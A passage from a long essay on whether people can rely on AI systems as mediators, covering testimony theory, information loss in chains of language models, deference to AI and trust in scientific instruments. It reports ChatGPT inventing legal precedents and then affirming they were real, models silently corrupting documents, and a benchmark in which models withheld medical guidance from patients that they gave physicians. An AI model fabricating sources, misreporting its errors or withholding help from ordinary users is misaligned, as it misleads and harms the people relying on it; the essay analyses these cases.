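Agreement on a detailed claim is much stronger evidence than agreement on a claim with only two possible answers. In Laplace's example, one witness tells the truth nine times in ten and another seven times in ten, and both report that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the probability is 2079/2080, because two liars would rarely pick the same wrong number by chance. The calculation holds only if the witnesses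 did not conspire.

The same method shows that premise 2 is too strong. Suppose a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand. Laplace's calculation gives a probability of 9/10 that he is right. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and he reports the white one, the probability falls to 9/1008, less than one in a hundred, because he could have made the same false report after a draw of any of the 999 black balls. In both cases the report is the hearer's only evidence of what was drawn, but her knowledge of the urn's contents gives her reason to accept the first report and doubt the second. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, adds that when an unlikely report does lower a witness's credibility, agreement with independent witnesses can restore it.

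So the second premise should be that people cannot *always* tell. If a mediator alters a share *e* of its reports and the hearer notices a share *d* of the alterations, undetected errors remain in *e*(1 − *d*) of the reports. For example, if the mediator alters one report in ten and she notices half of the alterations, one report in twenty contains an undetected error. This share is above zero unless the mediator never alters a report or the hearer notices every alteration. The third premise therefore still holds for nearly all mediators, although the risk may be tiny.

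### Measured chains of language models

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had chains of language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to a hundred times, and measured how much accuracy was lost. One news item originally described a lorry driver fined by a court after his load of slabs fell off on a bend. After a hundred rounds through Thai, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for an accident that now included an explosion. On news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, where the loss per round was slight. The models were small and are now old, and tighter instructions reduced the distortion.

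An earlier study instructed 15 agents driven by language models to be accurate as they passed a message along a chain, and the message survived well. When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the study without that instruction, the message drifted from the original significantly faster.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on realistic office work. They gave each model a real document and asked for a reversible change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. They then had it undo the change in a fresh session, so a perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, or twenty steps, the average model had lost about half of the content by the researchers' scoring, and the best three had lost about a quarter. The test dates from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

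A constant rate of loss per link does not describe these chains well. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps, at 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100, but ended at 48.3 and 64.1. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 after one round trip. Losing the same share on each of ten round trips, as in Hooper's rule, would have left it near 72, but it ended at 80.9. This comparison is rough because the scores measure similarity to the original, not the probability that a statement is true. The type of document also matters, since 17 of the 19 models returned Python code intact.

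Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse, severe and silent, which fits premise 2. But nobody read the documents in the simulation, so the result shows that models introduce errors, but not that people would miss them. The researchers found the errors by comparing each document with its original, and a person who still has the original can do the same.

### The data processing inequality

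A theorem in information theory can look like a proof of the whole argument. Call the fact *X*, the material that the mediator works from *Y*, and the mediator's output *Z*. The mutual information I(X;Y), which has the bit as its unit, is the average amount by which learning *Y* reduces a person's uncertainty about *X*. According to the data processing inequality,

if X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

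An output cannot contain more information about a fact than the material the mediator made it from. The arrows stand for the condition that the output (Z) depends on the fact (X) only through the material (Y). Venkataramanan (2015) writes this condition as P(Z|X,Y) = P(Z|Y) in *4F5*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes.

In lecture slides for a Duke University course, Xie sums up the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The two sides of the inequality are equal when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, meaning that someone who has the output would learn nothing more about the fact from the material. The theorem therefore allows a mediator to lose no information about the fact, as with a perfect copy or a summary that drops only what is irrelevant.

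The argument also doesn't apply when the intermediary has another source. A copyist who compares two manuscripts can correct a mistake in the one he is copying, and a legal database can show that a later court has overruled the decision on the screen. In both cases, the output may contain more information about the fact in question than the document the reader would otherwise have used.

The theorem also leaves out the work of extracting information. Mathematically, 40,000 pages of documents contain at least as much information as an accurate summary of them, but a lawyer with one evening can use only the summary. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard measures of information fail here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level, started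 from the rules and no human examples. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, since the rules and the training procedure are simple to describe, yet nobody can read good moves off the rules. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, and on that measure processing can create information. Their work is about training models, not human readers, so it doesn't show that summaries leave people better informed, only that the theorem can't rule this out.

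### The missing comparison

Most importantly, the inequality compares an output with the mediator's input, while premise 4 is about what the person could have found out alone. Suppose a reader judging a yes/no question alone is right 70% of the time. The table compares her with chains of relays that are each right 90% of the time and err independently, on a question where both answers start out equally likely.

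| Source of the answer | Chance that every relay was faithful | Chance that the answer is right | Information about the fact (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.531 |
| Two relays | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.320 |
| Four relays | 0.656 | 0.705 | 0.125 |
| Five relays | 0.590 | 0.664 | 0.079 |
| Ten relays | 0.349 | 0.554 | 0.008 |
| The reader alone | no relays | 0.700 | 0.119 |

Each added relay loses information, as the theorem requires. Even so, the reader does better to believe a report passed through two relays than to rely on her own opinion, and she still gains slightly with four. With five, she should keep her own opinion. The first three premises are true in every row with a relay, so they cannot determine which choice is better.

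She can also use both. Adding a mediator's answer to what she already has cannot reduce the information available to her. If her judgment is independent of a two-relay chain, Laplace's formula gives their shared answer about a 91% chance of being right when they agree, and the chain's answer about a 66% chance when they disagree. A mediator makes her worse informed only if she gives its answer the wrong weight or stops gathering other evidence because she relies on it.

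Premise 4 also assumes that direct contact was available, which is often untrue. The jurors in the *Theaetetus* cannot go back and watch the robbery. A blind person who asks a model to describe a chart may have no way to inspect the chart. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), a paper on making data visualization accessible, uses the terms "verification disability" and "compelled reliance" to describe players in a game of telephone, who cannot check what they hear and must depend on whoever whispers it. People in this position run a real risk of undetected error, but they cannot look for themselves, so the useful comparison for them is between one mediator and another, or between a mediator and no answer.

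### Whether the argument proves too much

The senses and memory also alter, omit and add information. If the first three premises count against books and chatbots, they seem to count against eyesight too, and the direct contact in premise 4 would then not be a safe standard of comparison.

Indirect realists give the strictest version of this argument. They hold that people perceive the world only through inner appearances that the world causes. Direct realists deny that such appearances come between the person and the object. In *Realism*, a discussion on LessWrong, the opening contributor sides with the indirect realists because light, the retina and nerve signals all come between a ball and the experience of seeing it, but then discovers that direct realists accept all of these steps. The objection to the mediation argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because it requires only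 a chain of causes that can introduce error, and both sides agree that such a chain exists.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a related difficulty in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He attacked what he called the myth of the given, the idea that experience supplies some knowledge that depends on no other knowledge and can support all the rest. He imagines a necktie seller who has just installed electric light. The man calls a tie green, then takes it outside and finds that it is blue. He learns to say indoors that a tie merely looks green. For Sellars, knowing by sight that something is green requires knowing which conditions are good for judging colours. He argued that even plain observation depends on other beliefs, many of which people get from someone else. He did not argue that people see only inner images.

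A defender could reply that the senses are by definition not mediators, because a mediator carries information to someone who has not observed the fact. But the reasoning from premise 1 to premise 3 does not use that definition, so excluding the senses does not explain why the same reasoning fails for them.

A better reply is that action and the other senses correct mistakes of perception. A straight stick looks bent in water, but a hand run along it feels no bend. Someone who misjudges the height of a step stumbles and adjusts. These corrections are fast and frequent, and the causes of an optical illusion do not affect touch. Quattrociocchi and colleagues similarly concede that human judgment is slow and biased, but add that the world, other people and institutions continually check its errors. But a false statement about *Blackwell* reads as smoothly as a true one, and nothing on the page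 exposes the error before an opponent or a judge looks up the case.

This reply saves the argument only by changing its subject. It separates sources that are regularly corrected from those that are not, and either group can include both direct and mediated sources. A hiker with a faulty map finds out when the bridge isn't there, and a programmer who runs a chatbot's code may see it crash. But a person's own memory of a private conversation ten years ago may never be corrected. Direct observation sometimes needs help from other people too. Laplace remarks that if we saw a hundred dice all land on the same face, we should believe our own eyes only after examining the circumstances and consulting other witnesses.

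A different answer is that AI is unlike earlier aids. *Position* (2026) accepts that people have always relied on artifacts to remember and calculate, often without getting worse at thinking, but argues that AI may combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single step. Someone who uses a library catalogue sees the list of books, then the books, and can notice a mistake at either stage. A chatbot answer without sources hides those stages. This is a good reason to think that premise 2 is closer to the truth for such answers than for older tools. The fault is in how people receive the answer, not in mediation itself, and showing the sources would partly repair it. *Position* blames unstructured delegation and recommends redesigning how people work with AI rather than avoiding it.

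### Who checks the check

If every mediator needs a check, the check seems to need one as well. A lawyer who looks up a citation relies on the database, and anyone who audits the database relies on the court's records. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant applies this even to a person's own experience, arguing that identifying an experience requires a method, which rests on further assumptions. Another replies, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that people could not understand anything if every interpretation needed another, and they plainly do understand things. On this view, some propositions are part of the framework in which people ask whether anything is certain, so demanding a test for them makes no sense. Vātsyāyana similarly answered Nāgārjuna that people can use a source of knowledge without first certifying it.

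Neither reply gives a rule for when to stop checking a chatbot, but simple arithmetic greatly weakens the regress argument. Suppose one output in ten is wrong, and an independent check misses one error in five. The share of outputs with undetected errors falls from 10% to 2%, and a second independent check of the same quality brings it to 0.4%. Both checks are fallible and unchecked, but they still reduce the risk, so the regress is a problem only for someone who demands certainty. Dependence between the checks is a more serious problem. If every available check misses the same quarter of the errors because it shares their causes, the share of outputs with undetected errors never falls below 2.5%, however many checks a person adds.

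### A narrower argument that holds

The general conclusion doesn't follow from the premises about altered messages, because they don't cover the risk of error without an intermediary. A narrower conclusion does follow from the data processing inequality. Suppose a person can get the intermediary's material, interpret it as well as the intermediary can, and knows that the intermediary used nothing else. Relying on the output alone then cannot make her better informed than reading the material, and may make her worse informed, though it can save her time.

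Whether *Blackwell* supports the lawyer's point is close to such a case, because she can obtain the opinion and is trained to read it. But she cannot read thousands of decisions to find the right precedent, so she has to rely on something like the chatbot, a search engine or a colleague's memory. To choose among them, she needs evidence about how often each is right.

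## Whether a machine's output can be believed on its word

Choosing between a chatbot and a search engine requires evidence about how often each is right, but most people never collect such evidence about the people they believe. Someone who asks a pharmacist about a dose usually just accepts the answer. Philosophers call that answer testimony, a report offered as true, which the hearer may believe because someone gave it. They disagree about what entitles the hearer to believe it, and their disagreement bears on whether she may believe a chatbot in the same way.

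### Why people may believe what others tell them

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we trust witnesses because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. As Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, Hume thought testimony necessary to human life, and most philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that people learn from it, though they disagree about how and when.

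Philosophers who follow Hume are called reductionists because they hold that the right to believe testimony reduces to evidence of other kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require the hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning an unanswered reason to think the report false or unlikely. Elizabeth Fricker defended a more modest version in "Against Gullibility" (1994). In her version, the hearer doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable, but she does need grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject and should stay alert for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

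Thomas Reid took the opposite view in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He pointed out that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children, but it is strongest in them. A child who demanded evidence before believing anyone would never learn enough to judge the evidence.

C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), found an ambiguity in Hume's appeal to what "we" have observed. If Hume means what each person has observed, the observations are far too few, since hardly anyone has compared many reports with the facts. If he means what humanity has observed, the argument is circular, because the hearer knows about most of those observations only through testimony. Fricker's version is less open to this objection but doesn't avoid it entirely, because the certificate on the pharmacist's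 wall is also testimony.

Tyler Burge generalized the default in "Content Preservation" (1993), arguing that a person may accept what someone presents to her as true, if she understands it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards truth. Nyāya philosophers had defended a similar default against Dignāga.

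John Hardwig's "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally hold a belief even when she cannot assess the evidence for it, because having good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for the belief is itself a good reason to hold it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, have never examined the studies and could not evaluate them properly if they did. A layperson who insisted on working everything out alone would often end up with worse-supported beliefs, so it may be more rational for her to defer. Experts also have to rely on others, and Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work.

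This is a serious problem for the premise that direct contact with the facts would have been more accurate. But Hardwig's argument does not justify deferring to every source. The layperson needs some reason to think that the expert has good reasons, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be when she asks a chatbot.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow, 2025) argues that a machine cannot testify. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an action for which the speaker is responsible and can be asked for reasons. If nobody can hold machines responsible for their actions, they can't be held responsible for the quality of their claims either. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, makes a similar point about reputation. Its author wants people to stake some reputation on what they publicly assert, and thinks that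 even when two texts are identical, readers should care what thinking produced each one.

Another objection is that chatbots have no intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cites Bernard Williams, who held in 1973 that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not reflect what one believes. The paper also lists many authors who think that chatbots do assert things. It describes a way to avoid the dispute, which is to suppose that knowledge may pass from speaker to hearer whenever stored information reliably causes the sentence, whether or not it counts as a belief.

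An example from Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) supports part of this. A schoolteacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it anyway, because she thinks she ought to teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils learn truths from her, so a speaker doesn't have to believe what she says for others to learn from it. The example doesn't undermine Sparrow's argument about responsibility, though, because the teacher still decides what to say and answers for it.

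Responsibility matters to a hearer partly because people who must answer for a claim have a motive to get it right. Accountability is therefore evidence of reliability, but so are test results. A person can also supply the responsibility a machine lacks. For example, a pharmacist who checks a chatbot's answer and repeats it to a customer has testified. Sparrow worries about cases where the technology obscures who is vouching for a claim, or leaves people responsible for claims they never assessed.

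*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes an intermediate position. Much of the text that models learn from was testimony when people wrote it, but according to the paper a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The text's origin gives reason to believe a model's answer only if the corrections that kept human reports close to the facts survive training. The paper predicts that training preserves general patterns of language more consistently than exact words, sources' identities or reasons for doubt. The citation of *Blackwell* fits this prediction because its content was wrong despite its perfect form, though one case is weak evidence.

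Others think that chatbot answers are close enough to testimony for similar norms to apply. Freiman (2024) proposes a category of "AI-testimony" with three conditions: the output has propositional content, meaning it can be true or false; no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering it; and it seems to the recipient like something a human would say. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, builds on Freiman to defend "technological testimony". This approach doesn't require treating chatbots as people. But an answer that cites an invented precedent can meet all three conditions as well as one that cites a real precedent, so the conditions can identify AI-testimony but don't show when anyone should believe it.

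Petruzella (2025) says in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people argue with chatbots, accept their retractions and get frustrated by their evasive answers, whereas nobody argues with a thermometer. He uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant, whom one can question and hold to standards, and a mere source of information. He argues that people who treat chatbots as informants take on commitments, including a duty to evaluate without prejudice what chatbots output about their own inner states. He admits that his evidence about how people behave comes from introspection and product design rather than formal social science.

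People can question a chatbot as they would a witness, but they don't get the same benefits. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) analyses *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in which two lawyers filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned whether the precedents existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

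*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* suggests using testimony only as a model. Researchers would reason about AI systems *as if* they were testifiers, much as scientists reason with analogies, without claiming that the systems are testifiers.

On the third view, a chatbot's answer is like an instrument reading, so the user needs evidence that the instrument is reliable. Hila's *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2024) supports this view, arguing that language models can pass on information reliably but have no reflective grasp of why it is true. A rational person who cannot see the basis for a claim should then assess the reliability of its source. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) proposes that the classification should depend on the user. Users who take an answer at face value regard the chatbot as a testifier, and other users regard it as an instrument.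 This describes how people treat chatbots, but people can take an answer at face value when they shouldn't.

### A question about paracetamol

Suppose a woman is looking after her father, who has a fever. She asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and it answers 4 grams, which is the usual maximum. But her father weighs 45 kilos, and doctors may set a lower limit for people under 50 kilos. She did not mention his weight because she does not know it matters.

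If nobody vouches for the answer, she cannot believe it on anyone's word. She can still use it as a lead and look for the figure in the tablets' leaflet, which the manufacturer is responsible for. If she tells her brother that the limit is 4 grams, she is vouching for it herself.

If the norms for testimony apply, whether she may believe the answer depends on which norms we use. Under Burge's principle she may, because she understands the answer and has no reason to doubt it. Fricker would ask what grounds she has for trusting this source about medicines. She could judge a pharmacist by their licence, the setting and their manner, but a chatbot's manner is much the same whether it is right or wrong.

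If the answer is like an instrument reading, she needs to know how often the system answers questions about doses correctly. Suppose a hospital has asked it 1,000 questions about standard adult doses and it got 990 right. That gives her good reason to believe that 4 grams is the standard limit, even though nobody vouches for this particular answer. Without such a test, she doesn't have that reason, however sensible the answer sounds.

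The two accounts of testimony and the view of the chatbot as an instrument differ most when a user knows nothing about the chatbot's record and notices nothing suspicious. In that case, only the account that makes belief the default lets her accept the answer. If she knows the chatbot has a good record, all three views allow her to believe it. She can believe the answer even if it doesn't count as testimony, just as people rightly believe a thermometer's reading although nobody could hold the thermometer to account.

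Believing what one is told by default is hard to defend for chatbots. Reid based this default on a natural honesty that he attributed to people, and Burge based it on a connection between intelligible speech and reason that may not hold for language models. It is also more reasonable to demand a track record for chatbots than for testimony in general. Nobody could compare all human testimony with the facts, but a hospital can easily check 1,000 of a chatbot's answers about doses against a reference book.

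This requires someone to know the right answers already. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem for people who design AI to detect misinformation. They can know that the system has labelled a claim correctly only if they know it is reliable, and they can know it is reliable only if they know its labels are correct. An independent source of truth breaks the circle. Such sources are common for standard doses but much rarer for disputed political claims. Most users will also hear about the test from the hospital, so they need human testimony to treat the chatbot as an instrument.

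None of these positions protects the father. His daughter needed someone to ask how much he weighs, and evidence of accuracy gives her no warning of this because the answer is correct for the question she asked.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Once a source has a good record, the user has to decide whether her own opinion should still count. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should *replace* a person's other reasons for and against the claim. She adapted this idea, known as pre-emption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. The main argument for it, called the track-record argument, is that someone who mixes her own judgment with that of a more reliable source will be right less often than if she simply followed the source.

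Suppose a nurse and an AI system answer yes/no questions about whether two drugs interact. The system is right 90% of the time and the nurse 70%, their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. They disagree on 34% of the questions (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the system is right in 27/34, or 79%, of those disagreements. The nurse will therefore be less accurate if she sometimes keeps her own answer without a particular reason than if she always accepts the system's.

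Her opinion is still useful. When she and the system agree, their answer is right 95% of the time (0.63/0.66). A nurse who discards her own view would be 90% confident in every answer. If she adds it to the evidence instead, she will give the same answers but also know that the disagreements deserve checking first.

Adding her view can also change the answers when she knows something the system doesn't. Suppose the system is right in 90% of all cases, but in one case in ten she has noticed an important fact that nobody entered, and in those cases she is right 95% of the time and the system only 50%. Overriding it in just those cases raises overall accuracy to 94.5%. If she also overrides it in another tenth of the cases, where she wrongly thinks she has special knowledge and is right only 70% of the time, accuracy drops to about 92%. The benefit of keeping her own reasons therefore depends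 on whether she can tell when she really has special knowledge.

Jennifer Lackey, one of the main critics of pre-emption, argues that if an authority's word replaces all of a follower's reasons, the follower has no way to recognise when the authority says something outrageous. People who grow up trusting a corrupt authority would have no grounds for doubting it. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions count heavily as part of the total evidence.

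Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the standard objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI systems that outperform people in some field. Users may assume that such a system has already considered whatever they know. They also miss signs, such as hesitation, that might make them doubt a human expert. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own reasons and defers to it is left with none.

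Lange proposes that people defer to a proven system unless one of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the system's validated field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange calls this a total evidence view, but in practice it is closer to pre-emption with exceptions than to weighing everything together, because it asks the user to defer whenever none of the four conditions holds.

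The father's weight falls under the fourth exception, but his daughter can use that exception only if she realises, as a doctor would, that weight matters. The first exception is easier for her to apply, because a general-purpose chatbot has no validated field unless someone has tested it on questions like hers. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, and that some narrow systems for reading medical images come close.

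### When a particular answer deserves reliance

Karnatak and colleagues ask what a user needs to rely on a particular answer. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions. Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another.

- *Epistemic humility* means that the system makes the limits of an answer visible, tells the user what to do about them, and keeps doing so when she asks again. ChatGPT failed twice in *Mata*, first when it presented the invented cases without a warning and again when it reaffirmed them.
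- *Epistemic access* means that the user can see which evidence supports which claim and why the system selected it, and can challenge the result. A list of links is not enough.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice* means that the system doesn't discount people's knowledge or need for guidance because of who they are.

The humility condition would have helped the woman with the feverish father. An answer of "4 grams, but ask a pharmacist if he weighs less than 50 kilos" is no more accurate about the standard limit, but she would have learned from it that his weight could matter.

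Warnings can also mislead people about a system's ability. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, which answers questions from a fixed collection of reports. When it held about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took the refusals as a sign that the system worked poorly. Once the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could read a refusal as a judgment that the evidence was insufficient.

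For the third condition, the paper uses IatroBench, a test by Gringras (2026) of whether models cause harm by withholding medical help. In 22 scenarios, the same clinical facts came either from a patient or from someone presented as a physician. All five models compared gave the physicians more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem received a generic suggestion to see a professional. The scenarios concerned people who had already tried the usual routes to help or had no access to them. Of the responses that physicians rated as harmful because they withheld help, a language model acting as judge scored 73% as harmless. Counting only false statements would miss this harm, which comes from leaving out information the patient needs.

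It is less clear that the third condition is always necessary for justified belief. The good answer the psychiatrist got is no less credible because a patient got a worse one. The condition is easier to defend when prejudice affects the content, for instance if a system discounts what a patient reports about her own reaction to a drug. The framework also has no agreed thresholds. Karnatak and colleagues present it as a set of principles rather than a validated measure, so it is easier to use it to diagnose a bad answer than to certify a good one.

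### Plausible wording in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would object that much of this discussion treats a language model as a source that could deserve trust. They use the term Epistemia for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation, and this condition does not depend on how often the model is wrong. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much. They argue that automation bias presupposes a source that might merit trust, but a language model has no internal means of forming or revising beliefs.

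They support this by comparing human judgment with text generation in seven stages and finding a "fault line" at each. For example, models start from text rather than perception and social contact, rely on correlations rather than reasoning about causes, and have to produce something even when a person could notice they were unsure and withhold judgment. Readers treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy because in ordinary conversation they often are. In a mock-trial study they cite, jurors found confident witnesses more credible.

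Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models cannot suspend judgment is too strong as a description of behaviour, since the most cautious model in Demir's test of legal citations often declined to choose a holding. They also regard a model's expressions of uncertainty as wording with no inner signal behind it. Even so, such wording can help a user if it appears more often when the model is wrong, and researchers can test whether it does.

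Quattrociocchi and colleagues also see skipping evaluation as the main harm, even when the answers are true. The same complaint would apply to Hardwig's layperson, who believes her doctor without judging the evidence. The researchers could reply that the doctor has judged it, whereas perhaps nobody has judged the evidence for a chatbot's answer. But nobody judges each thermometer reading either, and it is enough that someone tested the thermometer. A person who accepts a true answer without evaluating it may understand less than she thinks, but her belief can still be justified if someone has tested the source on questions of that kind.

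*Beyond Epistemia*, published in July 2026, accepts the warning but argues that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare the wrong things. They compare a person who has a body, colleagues, institutions and a lifetime of experience with a model considered without its search tools, interface, users or the organisation that deploys it. People are often reliable only because records, replication and hostile reviewers catch their mistakes. Telescopes and databases contribute to knowledge when people control how they use them, even though a telescope doesn't perceive and a database doesn't remember as a person does.

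The reply illustrates this with two clinicians who use the same model. One asks it questions in isolation. The other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. The system also requires her to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record. The model's inner workings may be the same in both cases, but the second clinician has far better grounds for what she believes.

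Quattrociocchi and colleagues had considered such additions and called them partial mitigations, which might even make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for those answers. *Beyond Epistemia* replies that this verdict assumes only capacities inside the model count. The two sides still agree that a true answer can be harmful when it hides uncertainty or disagreement, and they recommend many of the same measures, including visible sources and human review.

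*Beyond Epistemia* has the better unit of analysis for deciding whether to believe an answer, because a user needs to know how the whole arrangement performs. But the example of the two clinicians is hypothetical, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues may be right about what happens in practice. The second clinician gains little if the guideline passages reassure her so much that she countersigns without reading them.

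## Instruments, simulations and computer proofs

Scientists had to decide whether to trust machines long before chatbots existed. They came to accept telescopes, microscopes, simulations and computer proofs, usually without being able to inspect the outputs directly. The direct checks they made were mostly on easier cases, so they needed some further reason to trust the machines on the disputed ones.

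### The telescope in 1610 and 1611

In March 1610 Galileo published *Sidereus Nuncius*, a short book that reported mountains on the Moon and four moons circling Jupiter. Nobody could see Jupiter's moons without a telescope, and hardly anyone owned one good enough.

The telescope had already worked well on earth. In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower, where they used the telescope to see ships two hours or more before the ships were visible to the naked eye. A sceptic could check a sighting by waiting for the ship to come into view. In April 1611, guests at a banquet on a hill in Rome used a telescope to read an inscription on the Lateran, more than two miles away, and anyone who doubted the reading could walk there to check it.

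These tests did not settle what the telescope showed in the sky. Galileo brought his instrument to Bologna in April 1610, and Martin Horky, an astronomer's assistant who tried it there, wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonders on earth but deceived in the heavens. Horky had seen fixed stars doubled, and four small stars beside one in the Great Bear, much like the ones Galileo claimed for Jupiter. (Many stars that look single really are double, so this was weaker evidence of a fault than he thought.)

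Horky was wrong about Jupiter, but he had some reason to treat the two cases differently. People knew what ships and letters looked like, which helped them tell the object from the blur around it, but they had no such knowledge of Jupiter. Most of them had also learned that the heavens were made of a different substance from the earth, so they could not assume light from there behaved the same way. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend emphasizes these difficulties in *Against Method* (1975). Bodhi's advice to check what one can and trust the source on the rest fails here, unless there is a reason to think the source is as reliable on what one cannot check as on what one can.

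Much of that reason came from other observers and other telescopes. In late summer 1610 Kepler borrowed a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. He and his companions each drew in chalk what they saw near Jupiter, without showing the others, and then compared the drawings. The Jesuit mathematicians in Rome at first saw nothing. Their senior member, Christoph Clavius, reportedly joked that someone would have to put the moons into the glass first. The mathematicians got better telescopes, saw the moons by December, and confirmed them to Cardinal Bellarmine in April 1611. They also told him that Clavius still doubted the mountains on the Moon and preferred to explain the patches by differences in density.

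Galileo then worked out how long each moon takes to circle Jupiter, and in 1613 he published forecasts of their positions. A flaw in the glass could have explained the moons only if it produced images that moved on a predictable schedule, did so only at Jupiter, and recurred in lenses ground by different people. Nobody had verified the moons directly, and even the spacecraft that passed Jupiter in the 1970s sent back pictures taken by other instruments.

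### The same dots under two microscopes

Ian Hacking took up the same problem for very small things in "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981). One of his examples is dense bodies, small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The dots could be artefacts created by the instrument or the preparation. To find out, biologists can place the specimen on a tiny grid with labelled squares and look at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The first instrument sends electrons through the specimen, and the second detects light that parts of it give off. If the same dots appear in the same squares, Hacking argues, it would be a preposterous coincidence for two unrelated physical processes to have produced the same false pattern.

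Suppose the grid has 100 squares and each instrument shows dots in seven of them. There are about 16 billion ways to choose seven squares out of 100, so two instruments that scattered false dots at random would match completely about once in 16 billion tries. As with Laplace's witnesses, this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they might not be, because a speck of dirt on the specimen could show up in both instruments.

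Hacking's second argument is based on the grid itself. Its makers draw it large, shrink it photographically and deposit metal along the lines. Each of several kinds of microscope then shows the lines and letters they drew. This is a better test than reading an inscription from across Rome, because the known object is about as small as the things in dispute and lies in the same field of view.

Bas van Fraassen, who thinks science doesn't require belief in things nobody can observe unaided, replied in 1985 that researchers select for agreement. They discard features that do not persist from one instrument to another and adjust their equipment to bring out those that do, so it isn't surprising that the pictures match. His reply is convincing when an instrument's makers tuned it until it agreed with an older one, but less so when the second instrument was already in use before anyone raised the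 question.

Agreement between laboratories has misled biologists. From the 1950s to the 1970s, electron microscopes in many laboratories showed folds called mesosomes in bacterial membranes. Most biologists now think the chemicals used to prepare the cells caused these folds. Nicolas Rasmussen (1993) uses the case to argue that agreement between techniques did not guide the researchers as philosophers suppose. Sylvia Culp (1994) replies that comparing different methods of preparation, including freezing, exposed the artefact. Even on her account, the many laboratories that prepared cells in the same way provided little more evidence than one would have, because they shared a cause of error.

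### Simulations that nobody can follow

A biologist can describe how each microscope forms its image, but nobody can follow the steps that lead from a large computer simulation's input to a particular result. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second completes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, and a person doing one a second would need more than 100 billion years to repeat them.

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if she could not know them all, given the kind of being she is. A program with secret code is opaque to outsiders only until someone publishes the code. An hour-long computation is essentially opaque to everyone, because it has more steps than a person could follow.

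Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in "Grounds for Trust", argue that people can still be justified in believing the results. Their view, computational reliabilism, extends the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even when the believer cannot explain how the process works. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is such a process:

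- Verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, for example on a problem with a known solution. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether a result survives when researchers change the model's assumptions.
- The history of successes and failures with the methods the simulation uses.
- The knowledge of experts, who choose the model and judge its results.

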